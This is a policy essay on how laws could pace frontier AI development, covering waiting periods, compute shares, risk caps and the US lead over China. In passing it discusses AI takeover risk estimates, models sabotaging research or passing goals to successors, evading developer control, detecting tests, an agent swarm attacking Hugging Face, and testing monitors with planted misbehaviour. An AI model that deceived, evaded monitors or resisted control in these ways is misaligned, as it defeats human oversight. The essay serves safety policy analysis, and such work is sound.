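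Anthropic's threshold for faster research shows how short the warning can be. Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to prevent theft and to monitor its own AI development by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August, it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR then investigated for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gave a best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

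According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. The range is too wide to be sure of that. If she is right, there were at most a couple of months of warning between the company's "not yet" and the crossing. The investigation took up a good part of that time, since a horizon that doubles every 89 days grows by about 80% in 11 weeks.

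Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company argued that the details could help competitors speed up their research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but a regulator setting a safety margin would still need to see the evidence.

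### Could forecasts fix a date?

Forecasters have not agreed on when a dangerous capability will arrive, so a legislature can't just subtract a margin from an agreed date and write the result into law. The AI Futures Project, the Forecasting Research Institute and the forecasting site Metaculus have all published dates, but for different events. The institute asks a panel of experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus.

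| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Probably in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of language, maths and video game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general AI system", which must also be able to assemble a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
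| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

The institute's dates are medians that assume the event happens before 2100, which its experts gave an 80% chance. The AI Futures Project's forecast is given here as thezvi describes it in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He disagrees slightly with the forecast and puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Different definitions explain part of the 23-year spread. AI could automate AI research long before it outperformed excellent lawyers, therapists and managers at everything they do. But people who expect automated research in 2027 mostly think it would quickly lead to AI that could do the rest, and the institute's median expert evidently doesn't. The panel answered before METR's report came out, so the report could shift some of these views. After it was published, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project,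 wrote that the intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capability through self-improvement) would be happening in 2027 "after all". But Mother Jones found a consensus, even among people who worry about such extreme risks, that the risks were more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Forecasters also disagree about what caused the recent acceleration. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If METR is right, each improvement should help produce the next. If spending is the main cause, the pace depends more on how long investors are willing to fund it.

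Past forecasts give little reason to trust a precise date. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. She had already raised her guess in case the trend was accelerating. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

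Another forecast was overtaken even faster. Researchers using data up to April 2026 predicted that models would be able to do seven-minute tasks without written reasoning by 2028, and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. Models become harder to monitor as they get better at this. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes on such tasks, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, though it nearly reached that test's ceiling too.

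Forecasters have sometimes overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, predicted that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months. Naam finds that it overestimated the length of the real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. Yet thezvi says progress at Anthropic doubled in pace several months earlier than in the scenario. Because the forecast erred in opposite directions on these two measures, a legislature using it would have needed to know which one tracked the danger.

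thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, and also if it has no fallback in case it arrives later. A law that only named a starting date would have trouble meeting both requirements. If the date were in 2027, the slowdown might begin decades before the danger. If it were in 2040, the slowdown might begin long after anyone could still use it.

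## How deep and how long should a slowdown be?

Even a regulator who knew the right starting date would have to choose how much to slow development and for how long. People have proposed slowdowns lasting from two weeks to ten years, partly because some ask how much time safety research needs, while others ask how much delay rivals would allow or how much risk is tolerable.

In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He believed developers could use the time for alignment research, which would greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. On that timeline, an extra year or two would at least double the time left to prepare.

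He thinks the same delay would have achieved little in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. Studying their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead ties the length of a slowdown to political support. He envisages ten years for safety work if countries cooperate closely, and one to three years if only the US government is willing. If only the leading company cares, it can use its lead over its competitors, perhaps two to nine months. He is estimating how much time politics might allow, and the safety work could need more.

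AI Futures Project proposed several more sizes in August 2026, as alternatives or for use together.

| Proposal | Size | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | An extra year or two before critical capability | His view of what alignment research could achieve |
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days after each new frontier model | A trial length that Anthropic may increase |
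| Amodei's legal waiting period | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Time for researchers to study the new model |
| AI Futures Project, compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Examples for a government to adjust |
| AI Futures Project, model age | No AI research with models under nine months old | A best guess |
| AI Futures Project, risk cap | About 1% a month per company | Worked back from the risk the US might achieve alone |
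| Greenblatt | Ten years, one to three years, or two to nine months | The amount of political support |

### What a waiting period does to the pace

During Anthropic's 14-day wait, staff may still use the new model for safety and security research once they have confirmed that internal use is safe, according to Mynavi News. The wait gives people time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The company could also drop it, since Amodei doesn't present its voluntary steps as permanent commitments, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

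How much a wait slows a company depends on how quickly it produces new models. If each generation takes *c* days of work and the rule adds a wait of *w* days, the pace falls to

*c* / (*c* + *w*)

of what it was. Suppose a generation takes 120 days and the law adds 75, the middle of Amodei's range. Each generation then takes 195 days, and progress runs at 62% of its former rate. If automation cuts the work to 30 days, each generation takes 105 days with the wait, and progress runs at 29% of the rate it would otherwise have reached.

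| Waiting period | Pace if a generation takes 120 days | Pace if a generation takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 68% |
| 60 days | 67% | 33% |
| 75 days | 62% | 29% |
| 90 days | 57% | 25% |

A waiting period slows development more as AI research speeds up, without anyone having to detect the speedup. This is a big advantage over a rule that somebody has to tighten at the right moment.

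The company would still produce a new generation every 105 days, slightly faster than the 120 days it took before automation, so the 29% is less drastic than it sounds. Many supporters of pacing want this kind of limit. In a comment that Zvi reproduces, Daniel Eth compares a pause to braking a car, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. A legislator who asks for "a slowdown of 70%" has to say whether that means 70% below today's pace or below the pace that automation would make possible.

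These percentages assume that researchers do no work on the next model during the wait, but they could keep working with older models. If they worked half as fast as they would with the new one, they would do 37.5 days' worth of work during a 75-day wait. A 120-day generation would then take about 158 days in total, and the pace would be 76% instead of 62%. In the 30-day case, they would finish the next model before the wait was over, and the pace would be about 50% instead of 29%.

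The table therefore shows the largest slowdown to expect from each wait. Companies might also save up improvements and make each generation a bigger step, since the rule limits how soon a model can contribute to research but not how capable its successor can be.

### Old models and small shares of compute

If work continues during the wait, the rule's main effect is that researchers always have to use somewhat outdated AI. AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is a much stronger version of the same idea. Suppose a company's models improve as fast as METR's quickest estimate, with time horizons doubling every 89 days. A 14-day-old model would then have about 90% of the newest model's time horizon, a 75-day-old model 56%, and a nine-month-old model about 12%.

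Like the waiting period, the nine-month rule would have its largest effect if AI is improving itself quickly. AI Futures Project hopes this will appeal to people who doubt AI will do so, since they would expect the rule to slow progress only slightly. The rule would also postpone the time when an AI is capable enough to sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next model. The public would usually get a model months before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders time to discover what it can do.

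Somebody would have to decide what counts as using AI for research, though. Using AI to design a new training method clearly counts, but it is less clear whether using it to repair the company's training software does. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could work this out with practice. It favors exceptions for safety research and monitoring, unless companies exploit them.

The group's compute shares would instead limit how much research a company can do. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on running finished models for outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. It would still serve its customers and keep its revenue.

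Safety research is often hard to tell from capability research, so AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of the work in the 25% share, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research there would fund the work alone and give the benefits to its competitors. The group would start with a share of around 5% and raise it only if the arrangement produced useful safety work without much capability progress. Even so, the group assumes in its modelling that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities.

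The Institute for Progress says leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. If a company uses 60% of its computing power to make models more capable, a 5% limit would cut that to a twelfth. Progress would slow by less than twelvefold, because it also depends on people's ideas. If the company's total computing power tripled, 5% of the new total would equal 15% of the old one. A limit set as a percentage therefore allows more computing power as the company grows, unless the regulator lowers it.

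Developers could also get round the limit through their customers. An outside firm could pay to run a model, collect its output and sell it back to the developer as training data. AI Futures Project would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

A more basic drawback, the group admits, is that a constant limit on compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when the risk is higher and the models are capable enough to help with alignment research. The nine-month rule does better because it allows faster progress at first and slows it more when models are more capable.

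### Where a cap of 1% a month comes from

AI Futures Project's cap on each company's risk, about 1% a month, looks like a strict standard, but the calculation behind it shows otherwise.

The calculation covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts at practically all mental work. For the sake of example, AI Futures Project supposes that this would take a year and a half at full speed, with a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking over. It guesses that regulation could lower the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies at 1% a month each for 17 months, the total risk is

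1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 40%

So the 1% is what the group thinks the United States could achieve alone. The group itself calls the threshold enormously high.

A monthly cap on risk also allows more total risk when a slowdown works. If the same three companies took 30 months instead of 17, each staying at 1% a month, the total risk would rise from about 40% to about 60%. Keeping it at 40% would require a cap of about 0.57% a month, and limiting it to 1% would require a cap of about 0.01%, or one in 9,000. Setting a limit on the total first and deriving the monthly cap from it would make more sense, so that a company gains nothing by reaching the dangerous stage faster.

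The 40% figure also assumes that the three companies' risks are independent. If they all used the same flawed methods, so that a failure at one meant a failure at all three, the total risk over 17 months would be about 16%. The true figure is probably between 16% and 40%, since the companies copy many of one another's techniques but have different staff and security.

Experience would do little to correct a bad estimate. A company with a true risk of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and a company at 3% a month has a 69% chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a company is within the cap, and evidence from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it. Less serious incidents might show that an estimate is too low, but somebody would still have to judge how much worse they could have been.

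The risk estimates are good enough to show that a limit of 1% a month is very lenient, but enforcing that limit would require telling a company at 0.8% from one at 1.2%, which they can't do reliably. Assessors could more plausibly judge which of two ways of building the same model is riskier, since many of their errors would affect both estimates equally.

### How much delay a lead allows

AI Futures Project accepts a 40% chance of an AI takeover because it sees no safer option. It assumes that a country can slow down alone only until its rivals catch up.

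The group estimates that China's best models are 4 to 8 months behind America's. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American work, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). The two estimates imply that Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its present pace without new American work to copy.

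Other estimates of the lead are similar. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 8 months, and Amodei at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Parekh. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says, and especially doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. That matters because a year's halt that ends with the two countries level is much less alarming to Washington than one that ends with China ahead.

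The deeper a slowdown is, the sooner it uses up a country's lead. Suppose the United States is 8 months ahead and China's pace doesn't change. If American companies stop completely, the lead lasts 8 months. If they continue at 62% of their former pace, it lasts about 21 months. Either way, they give up 8 months of progress.

Amodei's "extra year or two" is therefore longer than his own estimate of the lead would allow, except perhaps at the bottom of that range. He needs a larger lead, Chinese cooperation, or a rival that slows down when America does. He is working on the first two. In September he wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give them "breathing room" for pacing, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also proposed that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November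 he backed three bills on chip exports, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to The Business Times.

Tighter export controls could considerably lengthen the United States' lead over China, and with it the time available for a slowdown, if the estimates are right. The United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, and the Institute for Progress thinks that tighter controls could raise that ratio to well over a hundred, adding several months to the lead. Preventing distillation might add another seven months. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years. A paper Anthropic published in May made a similar case and put the possible lead at 12 to 24 months by 2028, according to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026).

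The seven months come from an estimate by the American AI industry, which would benefit commercially if distillation stopped. The longer leads also depend on Congress, allied governments and customs officers all acting. Because those leads don't exist yet, a regulator would be unwise to plan a two-year slowdown around them.

The remaining possibility is that China slows down when America does, without any agreement. mtslive's *America First* argues that if Chinese companies mostly follow American models, slowing the leaders might slow everybody without a treaty. mtslive acknowledges that this is speculation. Chinese laboratories have also invented techniques that American ones now use, and nobody has measured how much any Chinese model depends on American releases. mtslive suggests measuring this, which would be very useful because the safe length of a one-sided slowdown depends on the answer.

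The copying argument also supports delaying training or release better than it supports Amodei's waiting period, which restricts only what a developer does internally. Chinese companies can distil a model once it is on sale, so they could be training on its outputs while the developer was still waiting. A delay to training or release would give them less to copy.

AI Futures Project says American companies are far from being able to keep out state-backed hackers, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. Slowing down while quickly improving security could therefore leave the United States further ahead when its lead matters most.

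An agreement with China would remove most of these limits. AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, but that an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Within the United States, the leading companies are too closely matched for any of them to slow down alone for long, so a rule covering all of them can require a much larger slowdown than any one company would undertake voluntarily.

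### What can undo a slowdown

Computing power that builds up during a slowdown could make the next stage of development extremely fast. AI Futures Project calls it "dry tinder". Suppose a company's total computing power doubles during a two-year slowdown, while a rule cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 60% to 5%. If the rule then ends overnight and the company returns to 60%, its capabilities researchers will have twelve times as much computing power as the day before, and twice as much as before the slowdown. Progress could then be faster than if nobody had intervened.

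Requiring companies to spend the computing power on customers doesn't solve this problem, because they can switch most of those chips back to research. Ending the slowdown gradually would help more. If the regulator let the 5% share double every three months, the company would need almost 11 months to get back to 60%, and evaluators could test its models along the way. AI Futures Project thinks the danger is greater for international agreements, which last longer and could collapse suddenly. It has even proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for such agreements, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

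Companies can store up other things too. Before a pause, they could generate large amounts of training data for later use.

Better algorithms can also undo a slowdown while it is in force. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power each took to develop. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled every year, so a limit on compute should hold back more of this research over time. But Barnett concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow it dramatically.

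Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. If that trend continued, researchers would make up for a twelvefold cut in training compute in a little under two and a half years. They would probably need longer because they would have fewer chips for experiments, but a slowdown that limits only compute still weakens every year as algorithms improve.

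A company could also waste a waiting period by preparing products or planning its next training run, and become no safer. AI Futures Project's 25% share for safety research is meant to prevent this, but its risk cap rewards companies for lowering this month's risk and may do little for research that takes years to produce results. People doing safety work also need good tools. Anthropic used its models to find many of the security flaws it fixed during its delay, so a ban on using new models for *any* research could slow such repairs as well as the growth of the danger.

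### What a delay buys

Nobody has measured how much a given delay would reduce the risk. In AI Futures Project's example, using America's lead well lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, removing nearly half of it. If a year of safety work removed only a tenth, the same 75% would fall to about 68%. Both rates are guesses, and the benefit of a year's delay is more than four times as large under the first as under the second.

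These guesses rest on different views of what kind of problem alignment is. thezvi reads Amodei as believing that excellent engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If that belief is right, a few months of extra work on known weaknesses could be very valuable. thezvi doubts it and finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks AI can be built safely. If researchers still lack an essential idea, they might find it next month or in ten years, so the length of a slowdown would be a poor guide to its value.

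The slowdowns of 2026 provide a little evidence. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Those fixes are a real achievement, but their number is weak evidence about risk unless we also know how serious the issues were and how many remain. After a summer of interrupted work, Astra did better than an earlier model in OpenAI's safety tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse on honesty. Improvements made during a delay may therefore not carry over to a company's next model.

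Developers could collect better evidence fairly cheaply. Before a delay, outside evaluators could test a developer's monitors with planted misbehaviour and try to steal a dummy file from its most secure systems. They could repeat both tests, with new examples, when the delay ends and again after the next model arrives. The results would have to be compared with the developer's progress over a similar period without a delay, because the developer would have fixed some of the problems anyway. With a few such comparisons, a regulator could at least tell whether the sixth week of a slowdown achieved as much as the first.

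## What can a law fix in advance if not a date?

Legislators will probably have to write a law before anybody has made many such comparisons. They can't know when a slowdown should start or how long it should last. But they can settle who will decide, what evidence counts, and whether the developer has to prove that it is safe to continue or an official has to prove that it isn't. The burden of proof matters a great deal for frontier AI, because whoever bears it usually loses when the evidence is ambiguous.

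Most proposals use one of four designs or a mix of them. An automatic trigger starts a slowdown when a named measurement or event occurs. A standing limit applies all the time. A regulator with the power to halt work decides case by case whether to do so. A prohibition bars the work until someone shows it is safe.

| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Who has to prove what | How it fails |
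|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | The legislature, in advance | A test result or event named in the law | The tester must show that the model crossed the threshold | The law names the wrong measurement or level |
| Standing limit | The legislature, in advance | Records of compliance; no evidence of danger | The developer must show that it kept to the limit | The limit is too weak, or it slows harmless work |
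| Power to halt | An agency or a judge, at the time | Whatever the law lets them consider | Usually, the agency must show that the risk is too high | Officials act too late, or against the wrong company |
| Prohibition until safety is shown | Whoever judges the proof | The developer's evidence, or expert opinion | Those who want to proceed must show that it is safe | Nobody can meet the standard, or meeting it becomes paperwork |

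### Automatic triggers

Holden Karnofsky described the best-known version, the if-then commitment, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he worked on Anthropic's policy. If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development until they are. One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help.

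People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still agree on the rule. Someone who thinks it will never exist should expect the rule to impose almost no burden.

A vague term makes a trigger less automatic, though. If a law names a test score but also requires "adequate" safeguards, an official still has to decide what is adequate, and the length of the slowdown depends on that decision. Anthropic found the safeguards for its higher levels at least as hard to specify as the capabilities.

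The law also has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 both acted because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A legislature could copy this by requiring a slowdown unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. The test and the threshold would stay the same, but an inconclusive result would trigger the slowdown.

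### Standing limits

Amodei calls his waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. It applies even if nobody has detected a danger, and inspectors only have to check whether the developer kept to it. But it can easily be too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In the model, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait postponed it by 37 days.

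The delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal in its current form wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Their figures come from a single model of a process nobody has seen, but their explanation for the short delay is convincing. A legislator who wants a longer delay would have to restrict older models too, as the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule does.

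A standing limit can also be very strict. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to pace development today with almost no further preparation. Its simplest option is a pause in which companies must spend all their computing power on serving customers until the government has rules under which training can resume. This rule would be crude and would burden careful and careless developers alike.

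### A regulator with the power to halt

Amodei's November essay contains the most detailed proposal from a developer for giving officials this power. He wants legislation to follow five principles, which Stanton sets out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026):

1. Companies assess the risks every time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
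2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", but only through a well-defined process.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the same access as employees.
4. A waiting period keeps developers from immediately using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
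5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the last of these, an authority could stop the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain capability without meeting the matching safety standards, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). This resembles Karnofsky's trigger, except that officials would decide whether to act. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also thinks companies that comply should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause.

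The usefulness of a power to halt depends on how much danger officials have to prove, and Anthropic has described that standard in three ways within six months. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials stop or discourage a model's deployment if it posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". In October, the company's representatives showed members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower standard. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay required only an "unacceptable" risk.

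The word "imminent" would rule out most early slowdowns. If a model were a year of research away from building its own successors, a judge could reasonably find that nothing was imminent. By the time something was, automated research might have used up most of the warning time. The word "unacceptable" allows officials to act much sooner, but it doesn't specify what they will accept.

The draft bill also made it slower to suspend a model. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI first called the bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing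 House bill. He was harsher after Amodei's essay, which he praised while pointing out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported included none of its sensible proposals (Common Dreams, 2026).

In June, Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which American law treats differently. A drug company has to convince the regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A carmaker certifies its own cars, and the regulator has to find a defect before it can order a recall. Under Amodei's wording, frontier AI would be regulated more like cars, because the government would have to find an unacceptable risk before it could block anything.

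Officials can also have the power to halt an activity and good evidence for doing so, and still not act. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and the regulator grounded the planes only after many other countries had.

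The evidence would probably be worse for AI. thezvi worries that an unwilling company could easily game a risk report, and says that Anthropic has written one framework to satisfy California's law and has a separate policy that it really uses. He also finds that developers have not given embedded evaluators the same full access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures Project argue that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, and that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

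### Prohibition until safety is shown

If nobody can tell how dangerous a model will be, a natural response is to ban the work until somebody can. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

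The pause in this bill would end when the government had adopted regulations, even if no one had shown that development was safe. It could therefore end early because of a weak law, or last for years because Congress was deadlocked. The permanent ban has no restart condition, so no evidence could lift it. The ban in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement would end once there was broad scientific consensus and strong public support, but the statement does not define consensus. If it meant agreement among 90% of experts, slightly more than a tenth of them could keep the ban in force indefinitely.

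In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor smaller ones down to 10²², and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 38 times as much compute as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe. Developers couldn't get an exemption by showing that their model was harmless, which makes the treaty easier to enforce but would also stop a lot of harmless work.

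In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a more flexible version, in which the law would require developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. The requirement works like a prohibition that the developer has to lift again at each stage.

Safety cases are common in other dangerous industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require one for every offshore platform, and operators may not run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. But a safety case can be worthless. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had one when it exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had treated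 the task as paperwork.

For AI, *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, describes the main kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, or that the model wouldn't cause one even if it could. The argument from inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models become more capable. The argument from good behaviour is the hardest to support, particularly for models that can detect tests.

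An oil company can show the regulator its design before building the platform. A developer about to continue a training run has to make a case about a model that doesn't exist yet, and OpenAI's chief scientist does not know which abilities the next one will have. A workable requirement would probably have to divide training into short stages and require a case for each, covering only a small gain in capability. Somebody would have to decide how small that gain should be, so even a prohibition of this kind requires measuring capability.

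### Why a promise to act later may not be believed

A law that lets officials halt AI development implies a promise that they will use the power when they should. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why people might doubt such a promise. Suppose a government announces that it won't build flood defences for anyone who settles on a flood plain. Once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government builds the defences, even though it has learned nothing new and its aims haven't changed. People foresee this, so they build houses there despite the announcement.

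Frontier AI could produce the same problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that preparing safeguards in advance costs a developer 2. If its model becomes dangerous without them, a halt would cost the developer 5 and the country as a whole 8, while letting the developer continue would cause an expected harm of 6. A regulator deciding at that point would let the developer continue, because 6 is less than 8. The developer expects this and doesn't prepare the safeguards. If officials had no power to waive the halt, the developer would prepare them to avoid losing 5, and the halt would never be needed.

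If the expected harm were 20, the regulator would have a clear reason to order a halt, and the developer would know it. The problem is worst for dangers that are serious but not overwhelming, or that officials underestimate. The threat of a halt can work without being certain. With these numbers, the developer prepares its safeguards if it thinks the chance of a halt is above 40%, since 40% of 5 is 2.

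Anthropic's pledge to pause was easy to make in 2023 but looked very hard to keep by 2026, and the company could rewrite it without anyone's permission. A legislature has to repeal a law in public, which takes longer. That makes a law a more believable promise, but it also makes a mistaken law harder to correct.

A promise to *end* a slowdown has a similar weakness. Officials will take the blame if they let training resume just before a disaster, but few people will blame them for keeping a pause going six months too long. Companies that expect officials to prolong a pause will resist even a short one. A law can reassure them by making each pause expire after a fixed time unless the regulator publishes evidence for renewing it.

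Kydland and Prescott's argument favours rules only if somebody can write a good one. They were thinking mainly of economic policy, where governments had decades of data on inflation and unemployment. AI developers, by contrast, have found even their own thresholds ambiguous. A compromise is to write a rule that officials may override. For example, a slowdown could start automatically when a measurement reached a set level, unless the agency explained publicly within two weeks why it shouldn't. Officials could still use their judgement, but if they did nothing, the slowdown would go ahead.

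### How bank regulators used a formula

Bank regulators have tried something close to this. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, created a countercyclical buffer as part of the rules known as Basel III. Banks build up extra capital while credit is booming and can draw on it when the boom ends. The guide for setting the buffer starts from a country's credit as a percentage of its GDP and measures how far this is above its long-run trend. For a gap of *g* percentage points between 2 and 10,

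buffer = 2.5% × (*g* − 2) / 8

where the buffer is a share of the bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness. At a gap of 2 or less the guide gives zero, at 6 it gives 1.25%, and from 10 upwards it gives 2.5%. National authorities have to take the guide into account, but they may depart from it if they explain why.

The Bank of England departed far from the guide. British credit had grown so fast before 2008 that its trend stayed high for years afterwards. The gap between credit and its trend was therefore well below zero, and the guide gave a buffer of zero. The Bank nonetheless raised its buffer to 1% in 2017 and announced in December 2019 that it would go to 2%. When the pandemic arrived three months later, the Bank cut the buffer to zero at once so that banks could keep lending. A mechanical rule could have raised the buffer instead, because credit as a percentage of GDP jumps when GDP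 collapses.

Countries that had kept their buffers at zero had nothing to release in 2020. Partly for this reason, many authorities now require a positive buffer in normal times, a practice the Basel Committee endorsed in 2022. These authorities have in effect added a standing limit to a trigger that was likely to act too late.

AI regulators would be in a much worse position than the Bank of England. The Basel Committee could choose its values of 2 and 10 by looking at past banking crises in many countries, but nobody has such a record for frontier AI. A buffer that is too high also does only modest and reversible harm, since banks lend somewhat less for a while. A slowdown would have to start quickly and end gradually, which is the reverse of how the buffer works. Cuts to the buffer take effect at once, but banks normally get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. In that time, models'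 time horizons would grow about 17-fold at METR's fastest estimate.

### A treaty that started small

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging example, because it fixed dates and amounts while the science was still incomplete. It limited CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and damage the ozone layer. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and cut it by half from 1998. In the month they signed, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that linked the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica to CFCs.

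As the evidence came in, the countries tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. The protocol made that fairly easy. Panels of experts review the science at least every four years. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can deepen the cuts for a chemical that is already on the list, and the decision binds every party without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification.

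A law on frontier AI could likewise begin with a mild standing limit, set a date for each review, and let an agency tighten or relax the limit within a fixed range without going back to the legislature. Four years between reviews would be far too long, but quarterly reviews seem feasible.

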